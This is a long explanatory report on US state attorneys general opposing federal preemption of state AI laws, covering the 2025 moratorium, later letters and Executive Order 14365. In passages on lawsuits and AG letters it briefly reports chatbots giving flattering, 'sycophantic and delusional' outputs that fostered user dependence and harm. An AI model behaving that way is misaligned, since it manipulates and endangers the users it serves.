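# State attorneys general against federal preemption of state AI laws

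## What state attorneys general enforce and what preemption would remove

A state attorney general (AG) is the chief legal officer of a US state or territory. AGs advise their governments, represent them in court, and can investigate and sue companies on the public's behalf. Since May 2025, AGs of both parties have opposed federal proposals to stop states from making or enforcing laws on artificial intelligence. The displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption. How much authority an AG would lose depends on which state laws a federal measure covers and what, if anything, Congress puts in their place.

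### The office and its tools

The National Association of Attorneys General counts 56 attorneys general (AGs): one for each state, one for the District of Columbia and five for the territories. Voters elect the AG in 43 states. The governor appoints the AG in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming, the legislature chooses in Maine, and the state supreme court chooses in Tennessee. Popularly elected AGs are freer to set their own priorities than the others, according to MultiState's *AG 101*, a guide to the office. Most AGs therefore have some room to oppose a president of their own party.

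AGs also send joint policy letters to Congress and federal agencies through NAAG. It describes itself as nonpartisan, but some Republicans dispute that. Ken Paxton of Texas, Austin Knudsen of Montana and Eric Schmitt of Missouri resigned from NAAG in 2022 over what they called its "leftward shift", according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *National Association of Attorneys General*. So a state's absence from a NAAG letter is weak evidence that its AG disagrees with it.

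An investigation usually starts with a subpoena or a civil investigative demand. Either one orders the recipient to hand over documents or give testimony, and the AG's office can issue it before filing a lawsuit. In late September 2026, California's AG, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. His office was investigating incidents caused by the company's models, including one at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI software (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

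If the AG then sues and wins, a court can issue an injunction ordering the company to change its practices and can impose civil penalties. Penalties often apply per violation, so the total grows with the number of customers. Florida's AG sued OpenAI in June 2026, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The AG also wants damages and disgorgement, the surrender of profits made by breaking the law.

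AGs often work together. In a multistate investigation, one AG leads, the member states share what they learn, and a single subpoena produces evidence for all of them, according to *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation* in the lawyer's newsletter theinnovationattorney. These investigations can end in a joint settlement. States can also act together in a case they did not start. In October 2026, 40 AGs from both parties filed a notice in the bankruptcy of Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, seeking protections for children and for users' private conversations in any sale of the business, according to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

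### General laws and AI-specific laws

The AGs' main consumer-protection tool is the UDAP law, a statute against unfair or deceptive acts or practices that every state has. Broadly, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers, and unfair if it does them substantial harm that they could not reasonably avoid, though the tests differ from state to state. New York's statute covered only deceptive acts until the state added unfair and abusive ones, in its first major update in 45 years, according to Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026). UDAP laws apply to any product. Texas, Orrick also reports, used its consumer-protection law to get $1.25 million from Hyatt Hotels for advertising room rates without making mandatory fees clear.

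States are now using the same kind of law in several of their largest AI cases. On October 14, 2026, eight AGs, seven Republicans and one Democrat, filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing and letting harms to minors spread. Zweifel-Keegan explains in *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, that the AGs sued separately to put the cases before local juries.

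The complaint from Arizona's Democratic attorney general relies entirely on consumer-protection law and shows how much conduct a state can allege is "unfair" or "deceptive". According to Zweifel-Keegan, it alleges that OpenAI made deceptive claims about safety, suitability for teenagers, human oversight and app-store ratings, and hid design features, such as flattery and a human-like manner, that make users dependent. The unfairness counts concern an addictive product with inadequate age checks and testing, and unlicensed medical, legal and accounting advice. Another deception count covers poorly secured test environments and the hacking incidents that followed, which OpenAI allegedly kept from consumers. The states have yet to prove any of this. They are seeking penalties, deletion of data and injunctions that could halt the testing of advanced AI until the company puts specified safeguards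 in place.

California followed its subpoena with its own suit in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* invokes the state's unfair-competition statute and public nuisance law, both far older than the technology.

An AI-specific law, by contrast, is one that a legislature wrote for AI or automated decisions. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, for example, took effect on November 10, 2025. It requires a company that uses a shopper's personal data to set a price to clearly tell the shopper so, according to the law firm Kelley Drye (2025). Failing to disclose this violates the Act in itself, whereas under a UDAP law alone an AG would have to persuade a court that the omission misled or harmed people. New York has since opened an inquiry under the Act into pricing experiments at the grocery-delivery company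 Instacart, according to DLA Piper's *The State AG Dispatch* (2026).

Supporters of preemption can fairly argue, based on the breadth of the Arizona complaint, that general law already covers so much that states don't need special AI statutes. But the pricing law creates a duty that general law did not clearly contain, and companies can tell in advance exactly what that duty is.

Some AI-specific laws also leave enforcement to the AG alone. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act forbids, among other things, developing an AI system with the sole intent of producing child pornography or unlawful deepfakes, as Latham & Watkins explain in *Texas Signs Responsible AI Governance Act Into Law*. The AG must first give a company notice and a chance to fix the problem. Penalties then run from $10,000 to $200,000 per violation, and private citizens cannot sue, according to JD Supra's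 *New AI Regulations Come into Play*. If federal law stopped the Texas AG from enforcing the act, nobody else could bring a case under it.

It is not always clear which state laws count as AI laws. NAAG lists state laws on deepfakes, rent-setting software, spam calls and telling people when they are dealing with an AI, and most of these are easy to classify. But it also notes that 20 states have comprehensive data-privacy statutes, most of which let consumers opt out of high-risk automated decisions. These are harder to classify because the opt-out concerns automated decisions, while the statute as a whole covers personal data of every kind. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot* recounts that Kentucky's AG sued a chatbot company under such a privacy statute in January 2026, eight days after the statute took effect. Whether a case like that could survive a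 federal ban on state "AI laws" would depend on how Congress worded the ban.

### How federal law displaces state law

The power to preempt comes from the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023) distinguish two general kinds of preemption in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for the Congressional Research Service. Preemption is express when a federal statute or regulation contains words that displace state law. It is implied when courts infer the same result from a federal law's structure and purpose.

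Courts infer preemption in two situations. Field preemption applies when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room to regulate, as in nuclear safety. Conflict preemption applies when a company cannot obey both federal and state rules, or when the state rule is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve.

Congress can limit preemption with a savings clause, which shields certain kinds of state law. The wording matters a great deal to AGs because they cannot count on courts to preserve state laws. The Supreme Court has sometimes presumed that federal law does not displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless Congress clearly intended it to. But Adkins and colleagues show that the Court has applied this presumption inconsistently, and that since a 2016 decision lower courts have disagreed about whether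 it applies to express preemption. An express preemption clause also does not rule out implied preemption. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court held that federal car-safety rules displaced state injury claims that the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover.

All of this concerns laws that Congress passes and the regulations made under them. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) calls it "far from certain" that a president can get the same result by executive order.

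When Congress sets a national standard, it can make the standard a floor, which lets states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which forbids stricter state rules. In either case, Congress can also let both federal agencies and state AGs enforce the federal standard, which is called concurrent enforcement.

In this dispute, a moratorium is a federal ban, for a fixed period, on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ten-year moratorium proposed in 2025, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*. The White House's legislative framework of March 2026 instead urges Congress to adopt a federal rulebook, according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026).

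The usual arguments about preemption apply to some of these models better than others. Supporters, Adkins and colleagues write, cite the benefits of uniform national rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents cite policy experiments in the states, governments closer to the voters, and the role of state law in compensating people whom federal rules fail to protect. Uniformity supports a ceiling, and arguably a moratorium too, since having no rule anywhere is also uniform. Federal expertise supports only a ceiling, because federal experts write no rules under a moratorium.

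### An invented company under each model

Suppose a state requires companion chatbots to remind users under 18 every hour that they are talking to a machine, and a company called Bramble sells teenagers a companion chatbot that does so only every two hours. Bramble also falsely advertises that child psychologists review every conversation.

With a federal floor, Congress might require a reminder every three hours and let states require more frequent ones. If Bramble follows the federal rule but breaks the state's hourly rule, the AG can sue over the missing reminders under the hourly rule and over the advertisements under the UDAP law.

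Suppose instead that the three-hour rule is a ceiling and that state AGs can enforce it alongside federal agencies. The hourly rule would be preempted, and the AG would have no case under it against a two-hour interval. If Bramble let the interval slip to four hours, the AG could sue under the federal standard without waiting for a federal agency to act. The claim about the advertisements would be safe from preemption if the federal statute had a savings clause for general consumer law. A UDAP claim that a two-hour interval is itself unfair to teenagers would be much weaker, because Bramble could cite *Geier* and argue that the AG was using consumer law to bring back the hourly rule.

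Under a moratorium, there would be no three-hour rule either. Bramble could drop the reminders, and the AG would have no AI-specific law to enforce until the moratorium ended. If the moratorium exempted laws that apply to every business, the AG could still sue over the false advertisements. The AG could also argue that leaving out the reminders was an unfair practice, but would have to prove that it harmed teenagers. Under the hourly rule, the AG would only have to prove that the reminders did not appear on time. If the moratorium did not exempt general laws, even the case about the advertisements would be in doubt.

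### What the attorneys general asked for in 2023

In June 2023, two years before the dispute began, a group of 23 AGs told the federal government what they wanted from AI regulation. They were responding to a request for public comments on how to hold AI systems to account from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy. Colorado's Phil Weiser, a Democrat, led the group, as his office announced in *Attorney General Phil Weiser urges federal agency to prioritize transparent, risk-based approach* (2023). Tennessee's Jonathan Skrmetti, a Republican, also signed, and his office described the comment in nearly the same words as Weiser's office in *Attorney General Skrmetti Urges Federal Agency to Prioritize Transparent, Risk-Based Approach* (2023).

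The AGs wanted oversight to focus on high-risk uses of AI, with strong transparency and reliable requirements for testing and assessment. They also favored taking action against companies after they break a rule or do harm, as AGs already do under UDAP laws. They asked for concurrent authority to enforce any standards the federal government adopted.

The attorneys general made this last request because consumers already bring complaints to their offices. That is a good reason when consumers can see the harm, as with a chatbot that poses as a doctor. It is weaker when customers wouldn't know there was anything to report, as with a price that an algorithm has quietly raised or a failure inside a company's test environment. To find such cases, an AG depends on subpoenas and disclosure rules, and many of those rules are in AI-specific state laws. Concurrent enforcement would not protect those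 laws from preemption, because Congress could grant it and still bar states from setting stricter rules than the federal ones.

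## The ten-year moratorium of 2025 and its defeat in the Senate

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's package of tax and spending cuts. The bill went through budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster. Republicans could therefore pass the ban without any Democratic votes.

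### What the House text would have stopped

The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Subtitle C—Communications* (2025) provides that, for ten years after enactment, "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce any law or regulation" that regulates AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. States could still have passed such laws, but neither they nor their cities and counties could have enforced them.

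The definitions were broad. An automated decision system was any process built on AI, statistics or data analytics that produced a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making". A conventional credit-scoring formula would fit that description.

The moratorium had four exceptions. Two were for laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI or to speed up permits and similar procedures. A third allowed reasonable fees that treated AI like comparable systems. The fourth, which mattered most to attorneys general, allowed substantive requirements, such as those on design, data handling or liability, if they came from a generally applicable law and treated AI the same as non-AI systems with comparable functions.

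The drafters joined the four exceptions with the word "and". Under a literal reading, a law would have had to satisfy all four, and a consumer-protection statute would have failed because its main purpose is not to help companies deploy AI. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide by two supporters of the moratorium, treats the exceptions as alternatives. That reading is more sensible, but a company sued by a state would have had a strong incentive to argue for the literal one.

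The House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214 on May 22. Before the vote, Republicans narrowed the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce" and exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*. The first change probably did little to limit the ban, since almost any commercial AI product crosses state lines. The exemption would have preserved criminal bans on sexual deepfakes.

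### Three kinds of state law under the ban

If an AG sued a chatbot company under a UDAP law for falsely claiming that doctors check its answers, the suit would probably survive, because the same law would apply to a medical website that made the claim without using any AI. The suit would be weaker if the AG also asked the court to order a redesign of the chatbot. The company could then argue that the state was imposing a design requirement on AI, and that no non-AI product had a comparable function.

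Tennessee's Republican AG, Jonathan Skrmetti, raised a similar worry on June 18 at an event with two senators and Washington's Democratic AG, Nick Brown. He said AGs would have "an argument under the exception", according to the transcript in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium* (2025). But he expected large technology companies to argue that the ban blocked any consumer-protection case against a product with an AI component.

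The moratorium would have done more damage to bans on rent-setting algorithms. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, noted at the same event that San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis have such bans. Software that recommends a rent is an automated decision system, so the cities would almost certainly have had to stop enforcing them. Rewriting the bans to cover all software wouldn't have helped much, because the federal definition also covered ordinary data analytics. AGs could still have brought antitrust cases like the one Skrmetti cited against RealPage, a rent-setting software company. But they would have had to prove collusion, whereas a city enforcing a ban has to prove little more than that a landlord used the software.

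Many state privacy laws let consumers opt out of certain automated decisions. A business that has a clerk make those decisions doesn't have to offer an opt-out, so the requirement does not apply "in the same manner" to AI and everything else. The moratorium would probably have made the opt-outs unenforceable, but the same laws' general rights over personal data would have survived. Frazier and Thierer largely agreed, expecting broad privacy laws to stand and AI-specific provisions to be at risk. They advised states to write neutral laws instead, for instance by strengthening anti-discrimination rules for all automated decision systems used in lending. But the moratorium named automated decision systems, so the rules in their example might well have been blocked too.

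### The letter of May 16, 2025

Forty AGs wrote to congressional leaders through NAAG on May 16, two days after the committee approved the text. The AGs of Colorado, Tennessee, New Hampshire and Vermont led the letter, according to the Washington State AG's office. Two are Republicans and two are Democrats.

The AGs first argued that the ban would affect hundreds of existing and pending laws, some of them many years old, from both Republican-controlled and Democratic-controlled legislatures. The ban's broad definitions support the point about older laws, since companies were using statistical scoring long before chatbots. The pending bills are weaker evidence because most bills never pass. Supporters of the ban also relied on a count of bills when they warned that more than 1,000 AI bills had been introduced in the first five months of 2025.

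The letter listed six kinds of targeted law, covering AI-generated explicit material, deepfakes that mislead voters or consumers, rent-setting algorithms, spam calls and texts, disclosure that a consumer is dealing with an AI, and the use of people's identities in endorsements and other AI-generated content. The AGs added the privacy statutes of 20 states. The ban plainly put disclosure duties and rent rules at risk, but a spam-call law that applies whether or not an AI places the call would probably have survived.

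Their main objection was that Congress was offering no federal rules in exchange, which would leave Americans "entirely unprotected" from AI's potential harms. This was an overstatement, because on the ordinary reading of the exceptions, UDAP laws, civil rights laws and product liability would have continued to apply, as would federal law. Some of the signatories had said so themselves. The Massachusetts AG told companies in 2024 that existing state laws apply to AI "just as they would in any other context". Frazier and Thierer quote this statement to show that the ban would not have ended all regulation of AI. Arizona's 2026 suit against OpenAI is a later example of a state applying existing law to AI.

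The attorneys general would have been right to say that people would lose protections that only AI-specific laws provide, such as the opt-out from automated decisions. They could also have said that the remaining protections would be slower and less certain, because companies would litigate the exception.

Supporters replied that Congress had preempted states before without writing new rules. Frazier and Thierer cite the Telecommunications Act of 1996, the ban on discriminatory internet taxes and airline deregulation in 1978. These precedents are narrower than the moratorium. The tax ban did not affect other state internet laws, and airline deregulation stopped states from regulating fares and routes while federal safety regulation continued.

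In their letter, the AGs also drew a lesson from social media, where delay by governments had proved very harmful to consumers. Frazier and Thierer draw the opposite lesson from the 1990s, when they say the internet flourished because Congress held back. Neither example refutes the other, because Frazier and Thierer are describing the growth of an industry and the AGs are describing harm to its users. But the AGs' example is more relevant to the length of the ban, because a state that discovered a new kind of harm in the second year would have had to wait eight more years to enforce a law aimed at it.

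Finally, the AGs conceded that the federal government should handle the national security questions AI raises, and agreed that the United States should lead the world in AI. They offered to work with Congress on national rules, much as 23 AGs had when they wrote to the NTIA in 2023.

### Who signed and who did not

Forty AGs signed the letter, 37 from states and three from the District of Columbia, American Samoa and the US Virgin Islands. But PYMNTS's *Bipartisan Group of State AGs Press Congress to Nix 10-Year Moratorium* (2025) gives the number as 49, and a Senate Commerce Committee release refers to AGs from "40 states".

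The 37 state AGs who signed were all 22 Democrats and 15 of the 28 Republicans. The 13 Republicans who did not sign were the AGs of Alabama, Alaska, Florida, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Kentucky, Missouri, Montana, Nebraska, Texas, West Virginia and Wyoming.

Those 13 did not necessarily support the ban. Missouri, Montana and Texas had left NAAG in 2022. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to Congress against the moratorium in late June, and nine of them were from these 13 states, according to the list of names in a Senate Commerce Committee document. In Colorado, by contrast, the Democratic AG, Phil Weiser, helped lead the AGs' letter, while a spokesman for the Democratic governor, Jared Polis, said Polis supported a moratorium, according to IAPP's *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*.

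### The case for the ban and the attorneys general's replies

A company usually sells one AI model nationwide. If it can't cheaply make a separate version for each state, the strictest state in effect sets the rule for everyone, including people who can't vote there. Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that AI "doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce.

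Following many sets of rules is also most costly for small firms relative to their size, because a startup may need much the same legal advice as Microsoft but has far less revenue to pay for it. In the Senate Commerce Committee's collection of endorsements, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, a group representing startups called the patchwork "a complete barrier to entry." Frazier and Thierer give the example of bills then pending in New York and Illinois, each of which would have required AI developers to file a different kind of report and undergo regular outside audits.

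Supporters added that this burden would help China catch up, and that a pause would give Congress time to write one national framework. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the bill itself would create "a single national standard for AI" (Hayek, 2025, *California AG Urges Senate Not to Override State AI Regulations*), but the moratorium contained no such standard.

Attorneys general gave their fullest reply to the patchwork concern on June 23, when six of them and California's privacy regulator wrote to Senate leaders. In the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), they called the concern "overstated". They argued that state privacy laws closely resemble one another because states deliberately copy and coordinate, and that the technology industry has thrived under these laws. They also pointed out that federal medical and financial privacy laws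 let states add stronger protections.

This reply works better against the claim that state laws conflict than against the claim that they are costly to follow. State rules can differ without conflicting, and a company can often obey several by following the strictest. None of the endorsements the committee collected cites two state AI laws that a company could not obey at once. But complying with differing rules still costs money, and the success of the technology sector as a whole is weak evidence that a ten-person startup can afford it. Privacy is also a favorable example for the AGs, because state privacy laws share a common model, while state AI laws cover subjects as different as rents, elections and the safety of advanced models.

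The AGs responded to the China argument by accepting its goal. Skrmetti said on June 18 that he wanted America to be "AI dominant" without leaving consumers behind. The moratorium's supporters never showed how a law against deepfakes or rent-setting software would slow American AI research. Their argument is stronger against the New York and Illinois bills, which applied to model developers.

The claim that Congress needed time was the weakest argument for the moratorium, because the ban set no deadline for federal rules. If Congress had done nothing, companies would still have been free from state AI laws for the full ten years. At the June event, Brown accepted that Congress has the power to preempt state AI regulation but objected to using it when no federal protections existed.

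### The Senate version and the broadband money

Under the Senate's Byrd Rule, a reconciliation bill can contain only provisions that affect the federal budget, and the House's unconditional ban probably did not qualify. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore made compliance with the ban a condition of federal money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD). The program already had $42.45 billion, and the bill would have added $500 million, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025).

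The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, cleared this version in a ruling announced on June 21. She then reopened her review because senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. On June 27 she approved it again, on the understanding that the conditions applied only to the new $500 million, according to Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025).

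Spread evenly, the $500 million in new money comes to about $10 million per state, which many states could give up to keep their AI laws. Few could give up their share of the $42.45 billion, about $850 million each. Cruz maintained that only the new money was at risk. Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law & AI, thought a court would most likely read the text as putting all the money at risk, because nothing in it limited the loss to the new funds. Under the last version, a state that accepted any of the new money and then enforced its AI laws could lose "grant funds awarded" to it.

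The six attorneys general who wrote on June 23, all Democrats, objected to the funding condition as well as to direct preemption. Their letter came from privacy enforcers, which partly explains why it had six signatories rather than the 40 on the May letter, but it lacked the earlier letter's bipartisan support.

### The failed compromise and the vote

Cruz could lose only three Republicans and still keep the provision if all 47 members of the Democratic caucus voted to remove it. MultiState's *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?* names five Republicans who had raised concerns, including Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act, a law against unauthorized AI imitations of musicians' voices.

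On June 29 Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a new text that cut the ban to five years. It listed general laws that states could keep enforcing, including laws on unfair or deceptive acts or practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, image or voice. But these laws could address AI only "without undue or disproportionate burden". The text also lacked the House's exemption for criminal penalties.

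Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, argued that the burden test could undo the new exemptions. The ELVIS Act's burden falls almost entirely on AI companies, so it is arguably disproportionate by design. The test would also have complicated UDAP suits, since a company could admit that a law was general and still argue that a particular injunction burdened its model too much. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the deal by arguing that general laws were already exempt and the new text merely named some of them. That addresses the charge that the list was too short, but not the objection to the burden test.

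The deal lasted about a day before Blackburn withdrew her support on the evening of June 30 and joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole provision. Cruz told the Senate that the compromise would have "passed easily" and that Trump had called it "a terrific agreement", according to the Congressional Record. Cruz then withdrew the compromise and suggested that the Senate approve the deletion by voice vote, which would have left no record of individual positions. Blackburn asked for a roll call. Shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, casting the only no vote.

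The tally overstates the opposition to the moratorium. Cruz himself voted to delete the provision, as did Moreno and Chuck Grassley of Iowa. Grassley had said days earlier that he was leaning toward supporting it, according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025). Once the deal had collapsed, Republicans had little reason to go on record for a losing measure. If Cruz was right about how many votes he had, the Senate had been hours from passing a five-year moratorium.

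### How much the attorneys general contributed

The House passed the ban six days after the AGs sent their letter, but the letter's influence is easier to see in the Senate. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), Cantwell cited the forty AGs in her June attack on Cruz's text. On June 18, Blackburn appeared beside Skrmetti, her own state's AG, who gave Republicans a conservative law-enforcement case against the ban. On the floor, Blackburn named attorneys general among the people whose concerns the compromise had failed to meet.

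She also named governors and state legislators, who had been making the same argument. Hundreds of legislators from both parties had written to Congress on June 3. The 17 Republican governors probably had more influence with Republican leaders than the AGs did. They included the governors of South Dakota and Louisiana, the home states of Senate Majority Leader John Thune and House Speaker Mike Johnson, as well as Blackburn's own governor.

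The timing of Blackburn's reversal suggests that child-safety and consumer groups also influenced her. She had heard the objections of attorneys general and governors before June 29 and made the deal anyway. On June 30, more than 130 child-safety and consumer organizations attacked its wording, warning that the burden test endangered the laws the deal was supposed to protect, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. Blackburn dropped the deal that night, citing "problems with the language". The groups' objection closely matches her explanation, though this doesn't prove that they changed her mind.

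The AGs therefore seem to have been an important part of a broad opposition, and Blackburn's decision seems to have settled the matter. She had not opposed preemption in general. In *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), she said that Congress could not block the states "until" it passed its own preemptive federal laws on children's safety and online privacy.

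## The defense bill, the executive order and the Colorado lawsuit

Four months after the Senate's 99 to 1 vote, reports emerged that Republicans in Congress wanted to put limits on state AI laws into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress passes this defense bill every year, so members often attach measures to it that might fail on their own. The attorneys general had only these reports to go on, so they argued in their letters against a broad moratorium rather than against particular clauses.

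### The letter of November 25, 2025

Thirty-six AGs wrote to congressional leaders through NAAG, led by two Republicans, from New Hampshire and Utah, and two Democrats, from New York and North Carolina. They listed the same six kinds of state law as in May, according to NAAG, but also described harm that AI products were already causing. The examples included convincing "grandparent scams" against older people, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice. JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025) reports that they warned about AI tools "engaging children in highly inappropriate ways". The Morristown Minute reprints a passage in which the AGs described "sycophantic and delusional" outputs that drove people into mental illness, suicide and violence.

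The scams add least to the case, because someone who imitates a grandchild's voice to steal money commits fraud whether or not the state has an AI law. The chatbot harms add more, because UDAP laws are less certain to cover them and states had only begun to write rules for chatbots. A moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing those rules just as evidence of harm was coming in.

The coalition was four smaller than in May. The AGs of Arkansas, Colorado, North Dakota, Oklahoma, South Dakota and Virginia did not sign this time, while those of Idaho and the Northern Mariana Islands joined. Among the states alone, the number of Democrats fell from 22 to 21 and the number of Republicans from 15 to 11. (The summary page at NAAG has the postal code for Nebraska where the press release has Nevada. Nevada signed in May and Nebraska did not, so the press release is probably right.)

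Colorado's AG, Phil Weiser, still sided with his colleagues and endorsed their request in a separate letter. The five Republican departures are harder to explain. By then the White House had drafted an executive order against state AI laws, so a Republican who signed was opposing the president fairly openly. But 11 Republicans signed, including Idaho's AG, who had not signed in May.

Congress left preemption out of the final defense bill. It held no roll-call vote on the issue like the one in July, so it is hard to tell how much the letter influenced the outcome.

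### Bonta's floor and Weiser's ceiling

California's Rob Bonta, a Democrat, had written on his own on November 21 that any federal AI law should be "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could go further (California Attorney General, 2025). He pointed out that California has 32 of the world's 50 top AI companies despite its long record of regulating technology. This is decent evidence that the state's privacy law did not drive the industry away, but it shows little about the effect of California's reporting requirements for developers of the most advanced models, which the state had only just enacted.

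Weiser took a different position in his *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*. He opposed a long moratorium without federal rules because it might effectively give immunity to companies whose AI causes harm. But he accepted that a robust federal law should "in most areas, preempt state authority", provided that state AGs could enforce it. He had taken the same view on data privacy in 2019.

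He also conceded much of the patchwork argument, writing that Colorado's own AI law imposed costs on businesses that use AI in areas like hiring and that he had asked the legislature to revise it. But he called the draft executive order's threat to withhold money from Colorado unlawful, and promised to go to court if Trump adopted it.

Weiser and Bonta agreed about the defense bill because it seemed to offer no federal standard. If Congress had offered a strong standard that states could enforce but not exceed, Weiser could have supported it, but Bonta would have had to object. The joint letter avoided this disagreement by asking Congress only for "a substantive effort" with the states.

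### What the executive order could do without Congress

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) presents the order as a stopgap until Congress creates a "minimally burdensome national standard".

The order does not itself preempt state AI laws. They remain enforceable unless a court or Congress stops them, as the law firm ZwillGen explained in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025). Trump directed federal agencies to pressure the states through lawsuits, grant conditions and their own regulatory powers. The order applies only as far as existing law permits, which gives the government an answer to the objection that a president cannot repeal state law. But it also means that the agencies can do no more under the order than Congress had already empowered them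 to do.

### The task force and the list of "onerous" laws

The order gave the Justice Department 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force with the sole job of challenging state AI laws. The department did so in a memo of January 9, 2026, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. (In November 2026 it created a separate task force to coordinate its own enforcement against AI misuse, as Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reports.)

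The order lists two grounds for these challenges, plus a catch-all for laws that are "otherwise unlawful". One of the two grounds is preemption by existing federal regulations, but few of those deal with AI models, so state laws have little to conflict with.

The other argument is based on interstate commerce. Courts infer from Congress's power over it that a state may not discriminate against trade between the states or burden it far out of proportion to the local benefit. The government can argue that Colorado in effect regulates AI in Texas when a company changes the one model it offers nationwide to comply with Colorado's law. But state rules for many other products also affect what companies sell elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the cost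 fell on farmers in other states. An AI law that treats local and out-of-state companies alike would probably survive too, unless a company could prove an unusually heavy burden.

The Commerce Department had 90 days, until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include any that make AI models alter "truthful outputs" and any that force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. ZwillGen expected the targets to be bias testing, impact assessments and transparency rules. Six weeks after the deadline, Commerce had not published the list, according to Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026), and it appears not to have done so since.

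The delay matters because other parts of the order depend on the list, but the Justice Department can still sue over laws that Commerce has not listed. The delay also has not stopped White House officials from calling legislators in Republican states to get AI bills changed, as Axios also reports, since those calls need no legal authority.

The Justice Department has also taken sides in a Minnesota lawsuit. The state banned AI "nudification", the generation of realistic nude images from pictures of clothed people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Minnesota's AG, Keith Ellison, in July 2026 on free-speech grounds. The department filed a statement supporting xAI in August, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). On September 4 the court refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited three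 months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, and xAI appealed (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The decision therefore leaves largely open whether the ban is constitutional.

### Broadband money

Commerce also had until March 11 to make states with listed laws ineligible for some of their money from the broadband program, BEAD. The condition covers "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state has paid to build networks. The original program rules let states spend it on needs such as job training, telehealth and cybersecurity, according to StateScoop's *NTIA delays releasing guidance on how states can use 'nondeployment' BEAD funds*. About $21 billion remains, an average of $375 million for each of the 56 states and territories in the program, compared with the roughly $10 million per state in new money that the Senate's moratorium would have offered.

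The order's other funding provision is potentially broader. It directs every federal agency to review its discretionary grants and consider whether to make states with conflicting AI laws promise not to enforce them while they receive the money.

The BEAD condition is open to good legal objections. Supreme Court rulings such as *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) require conditions on federal grants to states to be clear and related to the purpose of the money. The infrastructure law that created BEAD contains no condition about AI, and it promised states their full allocations regardless of changes to the program, as StateScoop notes. The Senate had also just removed a provision that tied BEAD money to state AI laws. Courts usually give failed proposals little weight, but this one makes it harder to argue that Congress had already given Commerce the power to impose the condition.

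The order addresses the point about purpose by requiring Commerce to explain how fragmented AI regulation threatens broadband networks and the AI applications that run on them. The link is weak, since a state rule about hiring software does not make it harder to lay cable.

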